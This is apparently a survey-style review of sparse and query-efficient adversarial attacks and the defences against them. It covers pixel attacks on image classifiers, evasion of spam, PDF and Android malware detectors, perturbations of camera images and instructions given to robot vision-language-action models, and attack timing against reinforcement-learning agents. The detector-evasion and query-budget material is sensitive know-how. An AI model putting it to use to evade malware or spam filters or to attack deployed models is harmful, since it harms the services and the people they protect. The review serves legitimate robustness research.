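Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker with access to scores can sometimes fool a network by changing a single pixel. They used differential evolution, which improves a population of candidates without gradients. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and runs for at most 100 generations. In each generation, it makes a child for every candidate by combining the numbers of three randomly chosen candidates, queries the network, and keeps the better of parent and child.

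The best-known results for the one-pixel attack are success rates of 64% to 73% on three networks. These come from a Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred, rotated and noisy copies, and the test also counted images the networks already misclassified. On original CIFAR-10 images that the networks classified correctly before the attack, it succeeded 23% to 35% of the time. On ImageNet, it fooled AlexNet, an older network with only 57% accuracy, on 16% of 150 images. Image size probably explains part of the lower rate on ImageNet, since one pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002% of the ImageNet images that Su and colleagues used.

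Changing random pixels to random colours also worked fairly well, fooling two of the networks on 42% and 50% of the Kaggle images but the third on only 16%.

### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein's 2019 attack, CornerSearch, is more systematic. It tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, setting each of the three channels to 0 or 1. It then ranks these single-pixel changes by how far they push the scores towards a wrong class. If no single change succeeds, the attack draws random combinations from the 100 best, favouring higher-ranked ones. It begins with pairs and allows one more pixel each time a large batch of combinations fails.

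On one CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.6% of images and changed a median of 2 pixels, while SparseFool, which uses gradients, changed 12. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels and SparseFool 101, but CornerSearch failed on about 7% of the images and took about 55 times as long as SparseFool. Its ranking step alone takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 by 224 image. That step also tests each change separately on the original image, so it can miss pixels that help only in combination.

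### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, did away with the ranking and used random search:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours, and change the same number of new pixels to random extreme colours.
3. Query the model. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller swaps until the model errs or the queries run out.

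With a budget of 50 pixels, the attack might swap 15 at a time early in the run to explore the image, then one at a time near the end to refine a set that almost works.

Random search suits this problem because every candidate has exactly $k$ changed pixels, so the attack never has to project a perturbation back into the budget. It also measures the effect of each full-sized change directly, whereas a gradient attack extrapolates from a tiny one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared random swaps with swaps chosen from a gradient-based ranking, 1,000 steps into a search. On three ImageNet networks trained to resist dense attacks, the random swaps lowered the loss more often. The paper also found that the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of its removal and its addition, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This helps explain why the attack can build a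 good set one swap at a time.

Croce and colleagues also calculated how long the search takes on a linear model with $d$ yes-or-no features. Suppose $m$ of the features are useful to the attacker, who wants any $k$ of them and swaps one feature at a time. If the current set already holds $i$ useful features, a swap helps when it drops one of the $k-i$ useless ones and adds one of the $m-i$ useful ones outside the set. The chance of this is $\frac{k-i}{k}\cdot\frac{m-i}{d-k}$, and the expected wait is its inverse. Adding up the waits gives

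$$\mathbb{E}[\text{queries}] = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{k\,(d-k)}{(k-i)(m-i)} .$$

When 5,000 of 150,528 features are useful, finding 50 of them takes about 6,800 queries, compared with about 150,000 to measure every weight separately. The attacker needs fewer queries because it settles for a good set instead of the best one, and the saving shrinks when few features are useful.

On ImageNet, Sparse-RS with 50 pixels and at most 10,000 queries raised the error rates of two undefended networks to 98.2% and 95.8%. CornerSearch reached 82% and 72% with 600,000 queries. PGD0 reached 87.0% and 81.2% with true gradients, but only 61.4% and 51.8% when it estimated them from queries.

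Newer gradient attacks outperform Sparse-RS on some networks. On an ImageNet transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images correctly classified, compared with 30.5% for the projected version of Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS remains part of the standard evaluation because it can expose defences that work mainly by making gradients misleading.

### When the model returns only a label

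If a classifier returns only its top label, the attacker can't tell a change that almost worked from one that did nothing. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) shows that the loss can then take only two values, −1 for success and 1 for failure. With such a loss, an attacker using Sparse-RS couldn't tell which swaps help.

Label-only attacks on classifiers usually start from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong, and restore as many pixels as they can. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores pixel values in groups and undoes any restoration that makes the attack fail. Large groups save queries early on, but later they tend to include a value that must stay changed for the attack to work, so a small network learns during the attack how large the groups should be and in what order to test them. With at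 most 1% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image changed, RLGPA produced the wrong label the attacker had chosen in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for SparseEvo, an earlier attack that evolves the set of changed pixels.

*SegPAR*, published in August 2026, attacks image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel as road, person, sky and so on. A single query returns thousands of labels, and the attacker can count how many have changed, so label-only access is much less restrictive than it is with a classifier.

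SegPAR first queries the model on the original image and groups the pixels by predicted class. It then crops the region around each class and passes each crop to a small network, the attacking agent, which chooses pixels of that class and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 255. Searching class by class keeps the attack from using most of its queries on a few large regions that are easy to disturb. When the search stops improving, the attack keeps its best changes and begins another round on the altered image.

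SegPAR trains its agent with a reward that adds 1 for each label that newly differs from the model's original prediction and subtracts 1 for each that reverts. A switch from one wrong label to another doesn't affect the reward. Counting every label that changed in the latest step would also reward the agent when a wrong label reverted to the original one.

The experiments used 100 images from each dataset, at most 1,000 queries per image and a target of about 5% of pixels. They measured accuracy by mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, SegPAR lowered the score of PSPNet, a convolutional network, from 0.793 to 0.057 by changing 3.5% of the pixels. Sparse-RS, adapted to labels and given the same reward, lowered it to 0.139 by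 changing 4.9%, so the class-wise search seems to help. The scores of two transformers fell less, from 0.802 to 0.341 and from 0.780 to 0.481.

Adversarial training helped on Cityscapes, where one defended network scored 0.428 under attack and its undefended counterpart scored 0.101. On a dataset with smaller images, the defended network scored 0.297 and the undefended one 0.238. The pixel budgets are much larger than those in the classification tests, since 5% of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels.

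### Transferring an attack from another model

An attacker with no access to the target can run a gradient attack on a substitute model. Sparse attacks transfer poorly to the target because they alter the few pixels to which the substitute is most sensitive, and another network may be sensitive to different ones. Many also stop as soon as the substitute misclassifies the image, which leaves the image barely across the substitute's decision boundary.

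*Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether changes fitted to one network also fool another, using GreedyFool, which uses gradients to choose greedily which pixels to change. Changing 0.11% of the pixels fooled Inception-v3, the network the changes were fitted to, on every image, but fooled ResNet-50 on only 2%. Continuing well past Inception-v3's decision boundary, to 0.67% of the pixels, raised the rate on ResNet-50 to 15%.

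He and colleagues proposed TSAA, a generator network that turns an image into a perturbation in a single pass. It learns from the whole ImageNet training set, so it has to find changes that work on many images. One branch of the network outputs a value for every pixel, and the other outputs a mask that selects the pixels to change. Training rewards errors by the substitute and penalises the size of the mask. When they dropped the mask and penalised the perturbation itself, the generator still changed 83% of the pixels.

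A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so during training TSAA rounds each mask entry with probability one half and otherwise leaves it continuous so that gradients can pass through it. After training, it rounds every entry.

Perturbations from a generator trained on Inception-v3 changed 0.46% of the pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 64% of images and VGG16 on 86%. They fooled Inception-v3 itself on only 61%, so the generator loses some success on the substitute. To check whether the variety of training images mattered, He and colleagues trained a separate generator on each test image. Success on Inception-v3 rose to 87%, but success on ResNet-50 fell to 44%, as expected if fitting a single image harms transfer.

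Forcing a particular wrong answer is much harder. TSAA made other networks classify 4% to 10% of images as "bubble" and at most 0.4% as "vulture".

#### Controlling the density of the mask

The share of pixels that a generator changes, called its density, depends on the weight $\lambda$ of the penalty on the mask. Nobody knows in advance which weight will give the desired density, and the relationship shifts during training. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, published in November 2026, adjusts the weight after each pass through the training data. If $\rho_t$ is the measured density and $\rho^*$ the target, the adjustment $a_t$ and the new weight are

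$$a_t=\kappa\cdot\frac{\rho_t-\rho^*}{\rho^*}+(1-c)\,a_{t-1},\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\max(\lambda_t+a_t,\;0).$$

If the target density is 10%, a density of 15% makes the fraction 0.5, which pushes the penalty up, and a density of 5% makes it −0.5, which pushes the penalty down. The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $c$ determines how much of the previous adjustment carries over.

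The tests used ResNet-50 as the substitute, a target density of 10% and a cap of 10/255 on each change. The table shows average success rates in percent. GPG is a newer generator that learns to imitate PGD perturbations. The last column covers all ten target networks and counts an attack as successful only if it stayed within the 10% budget on that image.

| Attack | Five convolutional networks | Five transformers | All ten, at most 10% per image |
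|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 18.8 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 20.3 | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| TSAA | 25.2 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TSAA with density control | 40.8 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| GPG | 33.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| GPG with density control | 42.1 | 13.5 | 13.7 |

The last column weakens the case for generators. Without density control, more than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG exceeded the budget for their image, and when these count as failures, both generators do worse than the gradient attacks. With density control, both do better than the gradient attacks, though GPG only barely. A third generator, which restricts changes to regions that matter to the substitute, gained almost nothing from density control. The study covers only one substitute, one dataset and one target density. Its perturbations are also only loosely sparse, since they change about 5,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image by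 small amounts.

### What the queries cost

*STROKE* (2026), which describes another black-box attack, notes that the number of queries is often the main bottleneck when attacking a deployed classifier. The methods differ greatly in how many queries they need.

| Attack | What a query returns | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | Scores | 12,400 to 25,600 on average, depending on the network |
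| CornerSearch, 224 by 224 image | Scores | 401,408 for the ranking alone |
| Sparse-RS, 150 pixels, undefended ImageNet network | Scores | 171 on average, median 25 |
| SegPAR, undefended networks | A label for every pixel | 679 to 993 on average |
| TSAA | No queries | None, after training on a substitute |

The budgets and tasks differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of how many queries each attack needs. Still, a service that limits or charges for queries could make CornerSearch impractical but barely hinder Sparse-RS. Half of the attacks in the Sparse-RS row needed no more than 25 queries, which an ordinary customer might send in a few minutes. Withholding the scores would block Sparse-RS in its usual form, but the attacker could switch to a label-only method or a substitute model.

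Training a generator takes a lot of computation, but TSAA then needs only about 6 milliseconds per image. Its low success rate matters most to an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified. At the rate TSAA achieved with density control and a strict budget, an attacker who can choose among 100 images could expect about 16 to work, and could find them by querying the target model once per image.

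## When does counting changed features describe what an attacker can really do?

An ℓ0 budget counts every changed feature equally, however far it moves, and permits any combination of changes. Some attackers face nearly that situation. A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter spends effort on every replaced word, and each replacement may weaken the sales pitch. In the simplest filters, each feature records whether a particular word appears, so adding or removing a word flips one feature between 0 and 1. Each flip is a change of exactly 1, so the ℓ1 norm of the changes equals the ℓ0 count. Older security papers could therefore call an ℓ1-limited attack sparse without much inaccuracy.

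### Sparse and dense evasion of a linear filter

Demontis and colleagues compared two attackers of linear classifiers. The sparse attacker has an ℓ1 budget, which suits text, where the attacker aims to change few words. The dense attacker has an ℓ2 budget, which suits images, where many small changes blur the picture only slightly.

Suppose a linear filter has weights $w$ and the attacker changes the features by $\delta$. The score can fall by at most

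$$\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \,\sum_i |\delta_i| \;=\; \|w\|_\infty \,\|\delta\|_1 .$$

Suppose three features have weights 3, 1 and 0.5, and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 2. Moving budget from the second feature to the first lowers the score further for the same total change, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the first feature and lowers the score by 6. If no feature can move by more than 1, the attacker moves the first two features by 1 each and lowers the score by 4.

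*Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Demontis, 2018) gives the corresponding limit for the dense attacker, $\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$. The attacker reaches it by changing every feature in proportion to its weight. With an ℓ2 budget of 2 and no cap on individual features, the changes are about 1.87, 0.62 and 0.31, and the score falls by 6.4.

A defender facing a sparse attacker should therefore keep the largest weight small. Shrinking all the weights together doesn't help, because the score shrinks with them. But if the absolute weights of $d$ features must add up to 1, the largest is at least $1/d$, and it equals $1/d$ only when the absolute weights are all equal.

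Training can pursue this directly. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, and let $(z)_+$ mean $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Demontis and colleagues draw on a theorem by Xu and colleagues, which holds when no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Under this condition, the problem

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i \|u_i\|_1 \le c}\;\sum_i \big(1-y_i(w^\top (x_i-u_i)+b)\big)_+$$

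has the same solution as

$$\min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_\infty + \sum_i \big(1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)_+ .$$

The first problem trains the classifier against an opponent who may alter the training examples by a total of $c$. The second is ordinary training plus a penalty on the largest weight. With an ℓ2 opponent, the penalty is instead on the Euclidean length of the weights, as in a standard support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier.

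### Even weights on spam and PDF files

Demontis and colleagues tested these penalties on spam and on malicious PDF files. The spam filter used the 200 most informative words, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, each standing for an action performed by an object in the file. Removing a keyword could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to the highest count seen in training.

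The SVM that penalised its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. However, it used nearly every feature, a drawback on phones and embedded devices, where zero weights save time and memory. The team therefore proposed an "octagonal" penalty, a weighted average of the largest absolute weight and the sum of absolute weights. The table shows the share of weights equal to zero and how even the weights are, with 100% meaning that all have the same size.

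| What training penalises | Spam: zero weights | Spam: evenness | PDF: zero weights | PDF: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (standard SVM) | 0% | 37% | 0% | 47% |
| Largest weight | 4% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 86% | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| Octagonal penalty | 12% | 88% | 69% | 29% |

On PDF files, the octagonal SVM withstood attack better than the standard one, although its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the attacker not being allowed to remove keywords. The evenness measure covers every weight, but an attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the weights that make a file look harmless. Limits on what an attacker can change can therefore affect which of two classifiers is safer.

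The best penalty also depends on the attacker's budget. In one demonstration, the attacker altered an image of a 9 to make it pass for an 8. The standard SVM withstood the dense attack but not the sparse one, and the SVM that penalized its largest weight did the reverse. This was a single image, so it illustrates the theory but adds little evidence for it.

### Fifteen changes instead of two

Research on Android malware shows in more detail what each change requires of an attacker. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) attacked Drebin, a linear detector that inspects an app without running it. Its yes-or-no features include the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The researchers used 10,000 features and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless apps.

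The attacker knew all the weights and, starting with the largest, flipped each feature that would make the app look more harmless. After two changes, the standard detector caught only 60% of malware. A version with capped weights fell to the same rate only after fifteen changes. The paper describes this as an improvement of about ten times, but fifteen is 7.5 times two. The capped detector's largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the standard detector, and it caught only slightly less malware when there was no attack.

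The changes were not equally easy to make. Adding a permission doesn't affect what the app already does. An attacker can also add a web address in code that never runs, although a detector that examined only reachable code would ignore it. Removing a permission would disable part of the app, so the simulated attacks never removed any. Hiding a call to a system function is possible but risky. The attacker has to encrypt the code that makes the call, which may introduce other suspicious calls, and Android closes an app whose code fails its integrity checks. The simulation still counted a hidden call and an added permission as one change each.

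Evenly distributed weights also stop helping once the attacker can make enough changes. In another simulation, the attacker kept altering malware until its features closely resembled those of harmless apps, and then no choice of weights could separate the two. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the features themselves must be hard to manipulate. They also tried a detector that used only features the attacker couldn't remove, but it performed significantly worse even without an attack.

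### Does using fewer features help?

If spreading weight evenly across features makes evasion harder, discarding features should make it easier, because the remaining ones have more influence on the decision. Earlier work by Biggio, Zhang and their colleagues found that an attacker needed fewer changes to evade a classifier that used fewer features.

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the smallest successful change by the largest change possible with the number of features the classifier uses. Suppose a classifier with 784 features fails after a total change of 9, and one with 10 features fails after a total change of 3. The second fails after a third as much change, but that is 30% of the largest possible change, compared with about 1% for the first.

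Their experiments trained classifiers to tell handwritten 7s from 9s, using a penalty on the sum of absolute weights to discard features. Going from 784 features to 10 cut the ℓ1 distance to about a third, in agreement with the earlier work. As a share of the maximum possible distance, it rose by a factor of 4 for ℓ1 attacks, 7 for ℓ2 attacks and 10 for ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 figure looks wrong, because a third of the distance with 78 times fewer features should give a factor of about 26, but either figure is an increase. Accuracy fell by about 4.5%.

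The earlier measure is more relevant for a spammer, because rewriting three words is less work than rewriting nine, however many words the filter checks. Bao and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that attacked inputs stand out more when there are fewer features, and they did find that the statistical gap between attacked and ordinary inputs grew. That gap matters only if the defender also runs a detector that tests for it.

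Their ℓ∞ result doesn't depend on the division, because the distance rose tenfold before any division. It also fits the theory, in which a penalty on the sum of absolute weights is the matching defence against ℓ∞ attacks. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) reports a related benefit from making the input sparse. If an input of dimension $N$ has only $K$ important components, filtering out the rest cuts an attack's effect on a linear classifier by a factor of roughly $K/N$, with high probability. Neither result justifies discarding features when the attacker can make a few large changes.

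### Who can change single pixels?

It is harder to find a real attacker who can change 20 scattered pixels and no others. Someone who can edit the image file can change every pixel, and would stop at 20 only to avoid notice. Broken camera pixels are scattered, but nobody chose their positions to fool a model. *Sparse-PGD* gives broken pixels on LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical examples. An attacker might control individual pixels on a screen, but a camera filming it from a distance may blend several of them into one. A sticker can have any colours, but it covers a connected region rather than scattered pixels.

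A pixel count is still useful as a worst case. A model that withstands every change to 25 pixels also withstands every 5 by 5 square pasted into the image. But this test is far stricter than necessary for stickers. A 32 by 32 image has 784 positions for such a square and about 9 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 pixels, so a model that fails the pixel test may still resist every square.

### Counting patches, rows and columns

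Group sparsity describes stickers better than counting individual features does. It puts the features into groups, such as rows, columns or square patches, which may overlap. The size of a perturbation is the smallest number of groups needed to cover every changed feature.

Sparse-PGD handles groups by moving its mask from pixels to positions. Each position where a patch could go has a switch in a group mask $v$. The attack turns $v$ into a pixel mask by

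$$m = \min(\mathrm{TConv}(v,k),\,1),$$

where $k$ is the shape of the patch and TConv, a transposed convolution, stamps that shape at every position whose switch is on. The minimum removes double counting where stamps overlap. To decide which switches to turn on, the attack adds up the gradients of the pixels that each stamp would cover, then updates scores for the positions as it does for single pixels. The shape can be a square, a whole row, or even a heart or a letter.

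When patches overlap, the number switched on can be slightly higher than the number needed to change the same pixels. For example, a patch three pixels wide has three possible positions in a row of five pixels. Switching on all three changes every pixel, but so does switching on only the two outer ones. In simulations with fewer than five 3 by 3 patches, the number needed was still more than 95% of the number switched on.

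ATOS, the attack in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, doesn't fix the number or shape of the patches. It slides a window across the image and adds a penalty for every window that contains a change:

$$\sum_{\text{windows } g} \left(1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_{i\in g}\delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right).$$

As $\sigma$ shrinks during the attack, each term approaches 1 if anything in the window has changed and stays at 0 otherwise. The overlap between windows encourages changes to cluster. With 4 by 4 windows that move one pixel at a time, a changed pixel away from the border lies in 16 windows. Changing its neighbour affects only 4 more, whereas changing a distant pixel affects another 16.

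ATOS needed to change 98 pixels to fool ResNet152, an undefended ImageNet network, when it could scatter the changes, and 666 when it had to group them. The grouped changes touched 998 of the 8 by 8 windows used for measurement. GSE, another grouped attack, changed only 558 pixels but touched 1,392 windows, and it failed on 1.6% of the images, while ATOS succeeded on all of them. Which attack is sparser depends on whether one counts pixels or windows. The increase from 98 to 666 pixels also suggests that scattered-pixel results overstate what a small sticker could do, even before considering camera angle and lighting.

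### Budgets for attacks on robots

Many robot control models take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacks the images given to one such model, OpenVLA. It assumes that the attacker has the part of the model that processes images but not the parts that interpret the instruction and choose the movement.

The image encoder divides each picture into a grid of patches and gives some more attention than others. The sparse version of the attack selects the top 10% by attention, then uses PGD to alter only those patches so that the encoder's output differs as much as possible from its output on the clean image. No colour value may change by more than 4/255. In simulated tasks, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of the time without an attack, 25.2% with random noise and 100% under the sparse attack with six PGD steps. With four steps, it failed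 91.4% of the time when the attack updated only the selected patches and 90.7% when it updated the entire image, so the restriction did not weaken the attack.

Unlike stickers, however, the patches change with every frame, so the attacker needs continuous access to the camera feed and could use it to alter the whole picture. The algorithm as printed also starts by adding faint noise everywhere and restricts only the later updates. Restricting the changes to patches mainly makes the attack less visible.

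Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, attacked the instruction instead, training a small language model to edit it with tools that alter characters, replace words or insert clauses. The attacker could use the tools up to four times and make at most 200 character edits, each inserting, deleting or replacing one character. The attacker learned from the simulated robot's behaviour and needed no access to the control model's parameters.

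Across six control models, the average success rate fell from 93.9% to 73.3%, with an average of 13 character edits. Separate attackers trained for other aims made more edits: one lengthened the robot's action sequences by 55% with 122 edits, and another raised violations of safety and task constraints by 33% with 64. Each model faced about 60 test episodes per aim, so the averages are more reliable than the differences between models.

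An instruction's meaning matters most, and the edit count doesn't measure it. Changing "left" to "right" takes four edits, and a robot that then puts a cup on the right has followed its instruction. The training reward penalised tool use and edits, but didn't depend on whether the new instruction kept the original meaning. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be correct responses to a different instruction.

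### Adding prices and rules to the budget

A budget can take unequal costs into account by giving each change a price. Suppose changing feature $i$ lowers a linear filter's score by $h_i$ and costs the attacker $c_i$. With switches $b_i$ as before, the attacker solves

$$\max_{b}\; \sum_i h_i b_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i b_i \le B, \quad b_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad b_i = 0 \text{ for every forbidden change}.$$

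The ℓ0 budget is the special case in which every change takes one unit of effort and no change is forbidden. Suppose that adding a permission takes 1 unit and lowers the score by 0.5, while hiding a system call takes 3 units and lowers it by 1. A plain count favors hiding calls, because each change lowers the score more. But with 6 units of effort, an attacker can lower the score by 3 by adding six permissions, and by only 2 by hiding two calls.

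The score can fall by at most $B$ times the largest ratio $h_i/c_i$, so the defender should cap each weight in proportion to how hard its feature is to change, instead of making all the weights equal. The capped Android detector allows a separate limit for each feature, but the experiments used one limit for all positive weights and another for all negative weights.

A plain count of changed features works well for word-based spam filters, where adding and removing words take about the same effort, and for attacks that add permissions to an app. For PDF files, the count must at least be combined with a ban on removals, and for program code, changes must also be weighted by how hard they are to make. For stickers, the count should be of patches. For instructions to a robot, no weighting of characters is enough without a rule that the meaning stays the same.

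## How can an agent's own preferences show when to attack it?

A limit on the number of attacked time steps counts every attack equally, but in Pong, for example, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. Lin and colleagues contrast such a moment with step 84 of one episode, when the ball is about to drop from the top of the screen and the agent's policy favors moving up. A small perturbation makes the agent move down instead, and it misses the ball.

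An attacker who can strike only a few times has to recognize, while the game is running, the moments when the choice of move matters. Lin and colleagues use the agent's own preferences to find them. A well-trained agent should strongly prefer one move when only that move will do, and should have no strong preference when all the available moves are about equally good.

### Measuring the preference

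The attack measures how much more the agent favours its first choice than its last. Some agents output a probability $\pi(a \mid s_t)$ for each action $a$, including those trained with A3C, one of the two algorithms in the study. For these, the preference gap is

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t).$$

The other algorithm, DQN, trains a network to estimate Q-values. The attacker first turns these into probabilities with a softmax:

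$$\pi(a \mid s_t) = \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s_t,a')/T}} .$$

A higher temperature $T$ makes the probabilities less sensitive to differences in Q-values, and so more even. Lin and colleagues set $T$ to 1. At that temperature, two invented states with three actions each have very different gaps.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values, first state | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | |
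| Probabilities, first state | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Q-values, second state | 5 | 1 | −3 | |
| Probabilities, second state | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

The attacker strikes whenever the gap reaches a threshold $\beta$. With $\beta$ = 0.5, it would strike in the second state but not the first. The threshold replaces the explicit limit $\Gamma$ on the number of strikes, so the attacker controls that number only indirectly. Lowering $\beta$ produces more strikes, but how many depends on the episode.

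Once the attacker has chosen a moment, it treats the agent's least preferred action as the target class of an ordinary targeted attack. It uses a method by Carlini and Wagner to find a perturbation that makes this action the agent's first choice. In the second state above, the agent would take action 3 and lose 8 units of expected reward. In the first state, the same switch would reduce its expected reward by only 0.2.

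### A quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. The agents' input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The optimiser stopped once the largest change to any value was below 0.007, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. For each game and algorithm, the researchers varied $\beta$ and recorded the reward at each rate of attack. On average, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as the uniform attack did.

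That is a large reduction, but it still means about 250 strikes in a 1,000-step episode. The experiment also doesn't compare the timed attack with strikes at randomly chosen steps, so it can't show how much of the reduction comes from good timing and how much from the uniform attack using more strikes than it needs.

DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, though not in Pong. Since A3C generally plays Atari games better, Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust. Comparing two algorithms gives only weak evidence for this, because they differ in much more than skill. The test also did not include Rainbow, PPO, SAC or TQC, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) list as the most effective contemporary algorithms in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

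Speed is another obstacle to using the attack outside a game. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) classes Carlini and Wagner's optimisation as too slow to perturb observations in real time. An attacker can pause a simulator to compute the perturbation, but not a moving car. The attacker could use a faster method instead, such as the fast gradient sign method, because the timing rule doesn't depend on how the perturbation is made.

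### Timing by expected reward

In the same year, Kos and Song proposed a rule based on the agent's value estimate, the reward it expects from the current state onwards. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong whenever its estimate for the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4. Attacking every tenth frame regardless of the estimate took about as many attacks, so the difference in damage between the two methods came from timing. The five-game study couldn't establish that timing was the cause.

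They also tried computing a new perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reusing perturbations saves computation but doesn't make the attack sparser, because every frame is still altered.

An agent's value estimate can be high even when its next action doesn't matter. If an agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value, its expected reward is 5 both in a state with Q-values of 5, 5 and 5 and in one with 5, 1 and −3. An attacker who strikes whenever this value exceeds 1.4 would strike in both states, though a wrong action in the first wouldn't reduce the expected reward. The same attacker wouldn't strike in a state with Q-values of 1, −3 and −7, where a wrong action could reduce it by 8. The preference gap is 0 in the first state and 0.98 in the other two, so it correctly distinguishes the states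 where the choice of action matters.

Whether an attacker should strike at high or low value estimates also depends on the task. In Pong, a high estimate suggests that the agent is about to score. For a walking robot, a low estimate may mean that it is about to fall, and a small push could then topple it. An attacker might therefore do better to strike the robot when the estimate drops below a threshold rather than rises above one.

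### Weighting actions by their history

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep the idea of a gap but add a memory. Their rule adapts the weighted-majority algorithm, which combines the advice of several "experts" and adjusts their weights over time. Here each of the $d$ actions is an expert, and every weight $w_i$ starts at 1. At each step, the attacker computes

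$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{-Q(s_t,a_i)}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-Q(s_t,a_j)}}, \qquad c_t = \max_i p_i - \min_i p_i ,$$

and strikes if $c_t$ exceeds $\beta$. It then multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\, Q(s_t,a_i)}$, where $\eta = \sqrt{2\log(d)/L}$ and $L$ is the number of steps.

The minus sign in the exponent gives the worst action the largest share. With equal weights, the rule therefore responds most strongly to a state with one clearly bad action, whereas the original gap responds most strongly to a state with one clearly good one. For Q-values of 5, 5 and −3, the new gap is almost 1 and the original gap is 0.5. For 5, −3 and −3, the new gap is 0.5 and the original gap is almost 1, even though the worst action's Q-value is 8 below the best action's in both states.

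The weights can also matter more than the present state. With four actions and 1,000 steps, $\eta$ is about 0.053. If one action's Q-value averages 1 less than another's over the first 100 steps, its weight is then about 190 times the other's. This affects the gap as much as a difference of 5.3 in their current Q-values. An action that was bad for most of the episode could therefore trigger an attack at a moment when it is harmless.

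Yang and colleagues tested the rule in three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm, collecting bananas and driving a toy car. They blanked out the agent's observations, blurred them with a Gaussian filter or added a perturbation with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, far larger than the 0.007 used on Atari. The table gives the average return over ten runs with each kind of disturbance.

| Task and agent | No attack | Random timing | Preference gap, $\beta$ = 0.3 | Weighted majority |
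|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Toy car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Toy car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Weighted majority did the most damage in every row, and both rules beat random timing by a wide margin. But Yang and colleagues capped the random attack at 40 strikes per episode and don't report how many strikes the other two used. A rule that strikes more often would look better in this table even if its timing were worse. Weighted majority's advantage over the preference gap is also small in some rows. For the robot arm with DQN, the returns are 4.2 (with a reported spread of 1.0) and 5.2 (with a reported spread of 1.2).

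They also cite a theoretical guarantee that the method's total regret is at most $\sqrt{2\log(d)\,L}$. Regret compares the weighted choice with the best single action held fixed for the whole episode. Low regret is therefore only weak evidence that the attacker has found the best moments to strike.

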